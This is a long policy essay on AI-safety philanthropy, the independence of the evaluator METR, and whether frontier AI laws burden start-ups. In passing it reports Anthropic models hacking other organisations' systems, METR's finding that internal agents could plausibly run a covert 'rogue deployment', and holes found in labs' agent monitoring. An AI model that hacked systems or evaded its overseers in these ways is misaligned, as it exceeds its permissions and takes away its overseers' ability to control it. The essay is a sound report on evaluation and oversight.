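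Pledging Anthropic shares to charity also gives employees influence over the company. Most public shareholders will have little say, because one special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the general vote. But according to Mowshowitz, employees get a separate class of votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged, and founders and employees acting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This influence could make the company more or less cautious, depending on who pledges.

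In *The Flood*, Leicht sides with the safety movement but is alarmed by how much money newly rich lab employees may put into politics. He expects many of them to donate because most think the American government has handled AI badly. But only a handful of groups in Washington are ready to take the money, and they largely agree on tactics. He warns that if the money goes too visibly to too few groups, it will rouse opponents and could discredit the whole subject. He proposes building a wider range of organisations that reflect what donors actually believe. That would also make the accusation of capture harder to sustain, since many groups that disagree with each other would look less coordinated.

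### Would selling or disclosing settle it?

The couple's nonprofit could sell its Anthropic shares, perhaps after the kind of waiting period early investors usually accept. It would then have no stake in the company's future, so the first step in Bass's loop would no longer hold. The usual argument for keeping shares, that an owner can push a company to behave better, is weak at Anthropic because the founders outvote everyone else.

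A sale would not undo the gain already made. Later grants would still come partly from Anthropic's success, and an accuser could point out that the foundation had sold near the peak. The foundation would also still have some exposure to AI. Good Ventures owns hundreds of public stocks, and a broad portfolio of American shares now includes many companies that make AI chips, rent out computing power or own part of Anthropic. The friendships and the marriage would remain too. But the accusation depends on the foundation preferring Anthropic to its rivals, and a diversified foundation has no special reason to do so.

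Disclosure would be easier and could come first. The couple could name the nonprofit, the number of shares, the date of the transfer and any plan for selling. The kind of nonprofit matters too, because a private foundation must publish its grants and investments. Other kinds publish less about what they own, and some can lobby without limit. Levine's refusal to name the nonprofit is hard to defend now that the shares have a public price and his clients say they have nothing to gain. It also leaves Bass to guess, perhaps correctly.

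Neither remedy works as well for the lab employees. Thousands of people cannot all sell on a schedule that satisfies their critics, and many will give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time. Anthropic already works with one provider, Daffy. The organisations that run these funds report the grants they make, but they do not have to reveal who recommended each one. A safety group could therefore receive millions from Anthropic's staff with no public record of where the money came from, unless the group asked who the donors were and published the answer.

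## Are the outside evaluators independent of the labs?

According to METR's *Why donate?*, METR, the evaluator in Kevin Bass's loop, cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. The rule excludes donations from Anthropic's newly wealthy staff. But a lab can influence an evaluator without paying it, and critics doubt METR's independence for several other reasons.

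A third-party evaluator may give a model long tasks on a computer and record which ones it finishes, look for signs that it would act against instructions, or judge whether the evidence supports the company's own safety argument. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does all three. The leading labs treated these assessments as optional. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body they set up, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's own tests "in appropriate contexts".

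The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. On 12 September he proposed giving evaluators employee-like access to the labs, and named METR, a research nonprofit. Four days later the New York Post put METR on its cover. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks also criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

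### What METR may see and publish

That September, Anthropic brought in METR for eight weeks, with the option of an extension, to investigate four incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.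 Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to cut information in a few narrow categories. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the contents. METR takes no payment for the work, which its donors fund. But Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep it, so it could let the arrangement lapse after an unwelcome report. METR's main protection against this is that outsiders would notice.

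The labs seem to have wanted tighter control than this. Amodei had written in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, according to one person. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. The labs' fear that evaluators might pass trade secrets to a rival is reasonable, but the facts a lab most wants to protect may be the ones an outsider needs to judge the danger.

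METR also has better terms than Anthropic's other evaluators. CNA reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators on the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is on that tier, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom later. So Anthropic currently has the most control over outside reviews of one of the dangers it warns about most.

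OpenAI provides the clearest example of a lab influencing a report. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions were unchanged, but tone and emphasis affect what most readers remember. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

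### Old colleagues, shared donors and free tokens

Much of the case against METR concerns its origins. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led. Christiano had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and, according to the New York Post's account in The Blaze, had once shared a house with him. Beth Barnes, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team and made it independent as METR in 2023. According to another Townhall column, Christiano and Jason Matheny of RAND held early positions on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and some METR leaders have professional or family ties to Christiano. METR denies that these ties make it less inclined to challenge the labs.

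METR left Christiano's organisation before doing most of the work that critics now question, so these ties matter much less than they would if he still ran METR. The Post's other points are weaker. Barnes's links to effective altruism as a student, and the number of METR staff who came from Oxford, show that METR's people belong to a particular intellectual circle, some of whose members work at Anthropic. An evaluator and a lab that learned about AI risk from the same people might overlook the same things, even without any favouritism, which would resemble Kwak's cultural capture.

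The donors are a more concrete problem. Bass claims that Good Ventures funds METR, but METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, since it ends with "many others", and it includes pooled funds that can pass on money without naming the donor. The list does include people with financial interests in Anthropic. METR has received money from Schmidt Sciences, which is Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, and from individuals at Jane Street, a trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. It has also received money on the recommendation of Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

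Other supporters, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, are less plausibly part of a scheme to enrich Anthropic's shareholders. But the list gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether donors with Anthropic shares supply a twentieth of METR's money or half of it. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information, including information about funding and relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality, and only the lowest is public. Some of that secrecy protects the labs' unreleased models, but it is harder to justify keeping secret the size of a donation from someone who owns part of a lab.

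METR also accepts free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as testing, so the labs cover some of its running costs in kind. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of cash meets part of that requirement, but it still depends on the labs operationally to some extent because it uses their free tokens for engineering.

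Access matters even more than tokens. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale or its weights are public, but only the developer can grant access to its internal records, staff and unreleased models. METR assessed every American model in its *Featured Research* in partnership with the developer. The only assessments there with no company involvement cover the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. A lab that resented a report could therefore make METR's next one much less informative by withholding access.

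### Why METR refuses the labs' money

METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Beth Barnes says independence is expensive because the labs' safety arguments are increasingly complex and depend on details of how they trained their models. METR therefore needs researchers who could otherwise work at a lab, and it has to compete with the labs to hire them. This accounts for its large budget and its number of former lab employees, both of which critics find suspicious. An evaluator that hired nobody from the labs would look more independent but would probably understand the labs' safety arguments less well.

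Not every evaluator agrees that refusing payment is best. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from the British evaluator Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in larger and older industries, and should manage conflicts through clear policies. Fees would make the labs pay for being checked and make evaluators less dependent on a few philanthropists, but a lab could withhold them. METR has avoided that problem by relying on donors, some of whom own shares in the companies it examines.

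### What METR has published about the labs

METR's published work is better evidence about its independence than its staff's friendships are. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its employees' use of the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility of AI dramatically speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

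METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

Several other reviews follow the same pattern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR, in its October review of Anthropic's August risk report, questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, which a language model wrote, describes the March 2026 review in similar terms. A sceptic could say that METR criticises the reasoning but approves the conclusion, which is all most people will hear. But METR would also write such reviews if the risk really was low and Anthropic had argued for it badly. Nothing in the reviews rules out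 either explanation.

METR has had unusual access to non-public evidence. METR (2026) based its March review on an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report. For an earlier review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Readers cannot see this evidence and have to trust METR's account of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

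Some of METR's other findings were more uncomfortable for the labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment covering February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it found it plausible that the agents these companies used internally could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing, and that they had a reason to try. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted information important to its conclusions.

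METR's publications include two more examples. A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. The whole industry had reason to dislike a 2025 METR trial, which found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. According to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), the developers believed the tools had made them faster. METR cautioned that the result applied to one setting and to the AI of early 2025.

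Other results were favorable to the labs. METR's best-known finding is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years, which is good publicity for AI companies seeking investors. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, although METR warned that there were reasons to doubt a gain that large.

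For Bass's theory to work, METR must make Anthropic's models look powerful and Anthropic look safe. METR has published findings that do each, so the theory isn't absurd. But it has also reported that a company's monitoring has holes and that AI tools slow programmers down, which doesn't help a company look safe or its models look powerful. METR has claimed less authority than it could have, too. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with the labs as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements to evaluate models before release.

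I find the objection that METR reviews the results of policies it helped design more persuasive than the ones about Christiano or the donors. In September 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. It has since advised developers on these policies, and many labs have adopted them. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluators. METR took no money from the labs, but its reputation depends partly on the success of the system it assesses. Financial auditors face the same problem when they audit work they advised on.

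METR's investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents would be a harder test of independence than any of these reviews, because it concerns things that actually went wrong. METR had not published it by 5 November.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses him

In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from selling it other services, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also gave the job of appointing the auditor to independent directors instead of managers, and created a board to inspect auditors.

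Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They once sold ratings to investors, but since the 1970s bond issuers have mostly paid for them. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank that wanted a top rating for its mortgage securities could consult several agencies and hire the most generous one. Many of those securities later lost most of their value.

METR's refusal of fees removes one of these pressures, but a lab can still choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient. An experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to fix this. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted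 less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. METR's donors do roughly what the central fund did, but nobody assigns evaluators to the labs or routinely rechecks the evaluators' work.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot send its examiners home. Anthropic's arrangement is also smaller. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get rotating teams and decades of established procedure, while six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have them there, but would treat their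 findings as those of a pilot.

### What state laws would change

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, taking into account the organisations' independence from the industry. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits, so developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as banks looked for the most lenient rating agency. The scheme would have depended on the attorney general's willingness to remove lax certifiers.

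AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which people could report misconduct. That might discourage dishonest auditing, but it would not require any lab to have an audit. Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic supported, does require audits of the developers it covers. This helps auditors stay independent because a lab cannot respond to criticism by going without an auditor, though it can still replace a strict one if it is free to choose.

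Compulsory audits would also increase METR's importance, since few organisations have the skills to do them. To that extent, Erick Erickson is right to warn that the donors' nonprofits would supply the experts for any new agency. METR already helps the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency, NIST. Under its present policy, METR would gain influence from a new law but not fees. Officials therefore have reason to use several evaluators with different funders, and to compare METR's advice on what the law should require of evaluators with advice from others.

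### What the FTC wants from METR

On 30 September, METR published its president Chris Painter's written testimony to the Senate on incidents involving AI agents. The same day, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that the agency was investigating the leading American labs and METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The investigation had begun earlier in the year.

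On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that third-party organisations would receive theirs later. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand runs to 50 pages and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, without identifying them. By then it had not publicly confirmed any demand to METR.

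The FTC has only limited authority over genuine nonprofits, but it can demand information from witnesses as well as suspects, so METR's place in the investigation is not evidence that it did anything wrong. METR would be a useful witness because it has read unredacted company reports and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. By demanding METR's files, the government could get material that the labs made METR leave out of its public reports.

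## Would the rules the advocates want keep new firms out?

Erick Erickson warned that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop start-ups. American law contains no such process. Congress has not passed a statute on severe AI risks, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord President Trump signed in September with the heads of six technology companies is voluntary. Developers must instead follow laws in California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's AI Act. All four make the largest developers document their safety work and report serious incidents, but none requires permission before a company trains or releases a model.

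The claim that the rules would keep new firms out is stronger for some of the proposals than for the laws already passed. Its strength in each case depends on whom the proposal or law covers and what it requires of them.

### Who has to comply

The American laws cover a model if its developer used more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train it. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely following the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, used the same two thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

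| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023, never enacted) | Developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses; no numerical threshold | A licence, with testing, risk management and incident reporting as conditions | None specified |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute | Safety protocol, reasonable care, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
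| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | All: basic report on each model, incidents within 15 days. Large: published safety framework | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Same two lines as California | Similar to California, with incidents due within 72 hours, plus registration and fees | $1 million, then $3 million |
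| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Same two lines | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| EU rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Roughly 10^23 operations; "systemic risk" presumed above 10^25; no revenue floor | All: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
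| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Frontier developers above a revenue line, reportedly $500 million | Many of the state duties, with incidents due within 15 days | Reportedly $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | All: over 10^26 operations. Large: also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All: report on each model, incidents within 72 hours. Large: safety framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

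The figures are least certain for the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that the draft, unlike the state laws, had a revenue threshold for every frontier developer, but the amount comes from AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide for software buyers.

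Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee since 23 July. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that its full text is not public. The thresholds may change again, because Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect Democrats to control both houses after the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

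### What compliance costs

A law that costs each covered developer $2 million a year in staff time, reports and audit fees would take 0.4 percent of revenue from a firm earning $500 million and 20 percent from one earning $10 million. The smaller firm would pay nothing if the law exempted it. The next table applies this calculation to the audit rules in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act. It assumes that each firm has trained a model above 10^26 operations and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

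| Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share | Illinois audit? | FRONTIER Act audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |
| $50 million | 4% | No | Yes |
| $10 million | 20% | No | No |

Illinois leaves out the firm that earns $50 million, while the FRONTIER Act would make it pay 4 percent of its revenue, or $2 million. But revenue is a poor measure of what such a firm can afford, because investors pay for most of its work. It spends at least $333 million a year on AI, and $2 million is 0.6 percent of that. A start-up that can raise the money to train at this scale can also raise the money for an audit.

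Few official estimates are available to compare with the $2 million, and none covers a whole frontier safety law. When the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that developers report their largest training runs every quarter, it expected the work to take all companies together about 5,000 hours a year, or $1 million at $200 an hour. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. Neither estimate includes an outside audit of a frontier lab. If six evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, each cost $500,000 a year, they alone would cost $3 million.

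Official estimates can also be far too low. After the Enron scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission expected the new reports on companies' financial controls to cost about $91,000 a company, excluding the auditor's fee. In a 2005 survey by an association of finance executives, companies reported spending an average of about $4.4 million, with $1.3 million going to the auditor and the rest to preparation. If AI audits followed the same pattern, the $2 million could easily become $10 million.

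Even $10 million is small next to the cost of training the largest models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training had cost about $40 million, and that such costs were growing 2.4 times a year, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. The cost of reaching the legal threshold of 10^26 operations can be roughly calculated. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. The assumed $2 million is 1.4 percent of that, and counting failed experiments and researchers' salaries would make the share smaller.

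A much larger figure comes from the trade group CCIA, whose chief economist estimated in November 2025 that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress displaced state AI laws. He attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the total rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind and does not measure what a developer pays to comply with SB 53.

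### Licensing and the price of waiting

Of the proposals, licensing best fits Erickson's description. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 would have created a new oversight body to issue licences. It had no exemption for small firms, but it was only an outline, and the senators might have added one later.

Applying for a licence costs money, and the agency may refuse the application, but for a new company the greatest cost is probably the wait. A start-up that spends $1 billion over three years is spending about $28 million a month. If its licence arrives a month late and its staff and chips stand idle, the delay costs 14 times the assumed yearly cost of compliance. An established lab also has to wait, but it can keep selling its existing models, and it has a record to show the agency.

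The framework's use of GPT-4 as an example shows how quickly a licensing rule can extend to smaller firms. In December 2024, 15 months after the framework appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests, cost about $5.6 million in computing. That figure excludes earlier research, but many start-ups could still afford it. Requiring a licence for every model as capable as GPT-4 would now cover many companies that are not considered leading labs.

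Hawley and Blumenthal set a numerical threshold in their next bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would make developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that they would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. LegiSletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more. A minimum fine is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. The threshold is also based only on computing, so a new firm that crossed it with no revenue would face the same demands as Google.

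The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law include a requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But neither text lets an official reject a complete statement because he thinks the model is dangerous or the company unready. The requirement works like car registration and is a much smaller obstacle than the approval process Erickson feared.

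### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure rules cost new firms the least. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish seven facts about each new model, such as its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Most developers already publish these seven facts online.

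Large developers must publish much more, including how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found. The leading labs were already publishing safety frameworks and long reports on their models before any state required them, and the Illinois law accepts such a report as compliance. The rules therefore add little to their costs, but a company that has just crossed the threshold has to write its first framework. This gives incumbents only a slight advantage, because the newcomer can read their frameworks. Compulsory disclosure also lets a challenger see how its rivals test their models.

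Audits are closer to a textbook barrier to entry. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. Financial audits put small companies at a disadvantage even though nobody designed them to protect large ones.

Illinois avoids this by exempting firms below a revenue threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York. But the exemption is a political choice, and some advocates would narrow it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Her institute supports compulsory audits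 for all frontier developers. If "all" included firms with little revenue, the accusation of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

Auditors may also be scarce. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), very large developers need not hire a licensed verifier until a year after the government has licensed one with room for new clients. Large developers get no such delay for their yearly audit. After the act's first year, a start-up that has just qualified as large would have 90 days to find a competent auditor. Having to compete with OpenAI and Google for the same people in that time could hurt it more than the fee.

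### Liability

Amodei's September essay asked for transparency and audits but did not mention product liability. In Townhall, Erickson took the omission as a clue to Amodei's motives. He argued that liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more than a small competitor.

Liability does fall more heavily on large companies in some ways. A company with a billion users can cause more harm than one with ten thousand, and it has more money for plaintiffs to pursue. A start-up can lose no more than it owns, which gives it an advantage over a rich competitor when both take the same risk. But one large lawsuit can destroy a small company that would have won on appeal, and customers may prefer a supplier that can afford to compensate them. Liability also discourages a new firm's investors, because its cost is harder to predict than that of an audit.

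SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model, with a maximum of 10% of that cost for a first violation, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. SB 53 instead sets a flat maximum of $1 million, which is a far smaller threat to Anthropic than to a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, although a court can set the actual fine lower.

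Some proposals would reduce liability for companies that take precautions. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies certify developers who volunteer, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Such protection would favour incumbents if small firms could not afford to qualify. A small firm can publish a protocol cheaply, but if certification is expensive, only larger companies will buy it and the others will compete without the protection. Ball would license several certifiers partly so that they compete on cost.

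### A slowdown

A slowdown's effect on new firms depends on what the rule limits. One kind of rule caps the size or capability of any new model at about the level the leaders have reached. This stops the leading labs from pulling further ahead while letting the others improve until they reach the cap. Erickson put the gap between Meta's open models and the best closed ones at about four months. If his figure is right, a year-long cap would give Meta time to catch up, which counts against the claim that such a rule is meant to protect Anthropic.

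Another kind of rule limits how fast each company may improve its models. That would keep companies in their current order, since a firm four months behind would stay behind. Amodei's November proposals included limits on how quickly AI systems may improve themselves, which could have this effect if the limit were the same for everyone. A third kind requires permission for each large training run, which amounts to licensing.

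In all three, the leading labs keep an advantage that no exemption can remove. They have products to sell while they wait, but a start-up that is counting on its next model to attract customers may not. Even a cap that let challengers catch up technically could bankrupt those with the least cash.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions proposals of this kind for the next Congress, including mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act would grant a narrower power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a particular model if it presented an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the secretary made a new finding. Such an order would stop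 one company's work on a model while its competitors carried on, so it is hard to see how the labs most likely to build dangerous models would benefit.

The act would also forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Leicht described American policy in mid-2026 as "a licensing regime by executive fiat". A company without friends in the White House might prefer to that an order that needs written reasons and that a court can review.

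### Only rich firms burdened, or only rich firms able to pay?

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports two opposing views. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued that rules for frontier models would create costs specifically for companies with "vast resources", such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who would not have to comply. The AI researcher Deborah Raji said that only "a subset of companies" could cope with a licensing regime, which would further entrench existing monopolies.

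Levine was thinking of a start-up that builds smaller systems and never has to deal with the regulator, while Raji was thinking of one that wants to compete with OpenAI and must satisfy the regulator first. Both kinds exist, and a rule's design determines which of them it affects.

Levine is right about the state laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law put nearly all their costs on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But he exaggerated the advantage to everyone else, because saving $2 million a year does not help a start-up much against a lab that spends billions. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make an argument similar to Levine's. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

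Raji is right about licensing, which is what she was discussing. A high computing threshold would exempt most small companies, but not the few that try to enter the frontier market, because they have to cross it to compete. She would also be right about compulsory audits with no minimum revenue threshold, and about any slowdown that works by requiring permission. Levine's answer fits a slowdown that binds only the leading firms.

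Neither described the kind of newcomer that now matters most at the frontier, a lab with little revenue and a great deal of capital. Ilya Sutskever co-founded one, Safe Superintelligence, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, put its value at $32 billion. The Great American AI Act draft would have exempted such a lab entirely, which the post called the "Ilya loophole". Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would have to report on its models and incidents once it passed 10^26 operations. However much it spent, it would not need the audit until its revenue over three years passed $50 million, because the large tier has both a spending and a revenue threshold.

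Although the FRONTIER Act has tiers, its maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day applies to every frontier developer. In this respect it is harsher than the Illinois law, which fines only large developers for breaking the main duties. Under the federal bill, a company with no income could face the same maximum as Google for a late report.

### Releasing the weights

A licence that required monitoring or recall would effectively ban companies from publishing model weights, whatever their size. Ball notes that companies that publish weights often can't monitor how people use the model, and that anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards, frequently with little computing power. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

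The laws in force mostly avoid this. The state duty to protect weights from theft covers only weights the developer has not released. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they still controlled. It would also have held the original developer responsible for modified versions, unless someone else had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million to alter the model. Meta had a serious objection to this, because it would have been responsible for what strangers did to its models. A start-up that adapted Meta's model cheaply would have had no such duty.

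The EU exempts open-source developers from most of its documentation duties, but the exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. That threshold is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American one. A European company that publishes a capable model may therefore have the full set of duties, while an American company with a model of the same size has none under state law.

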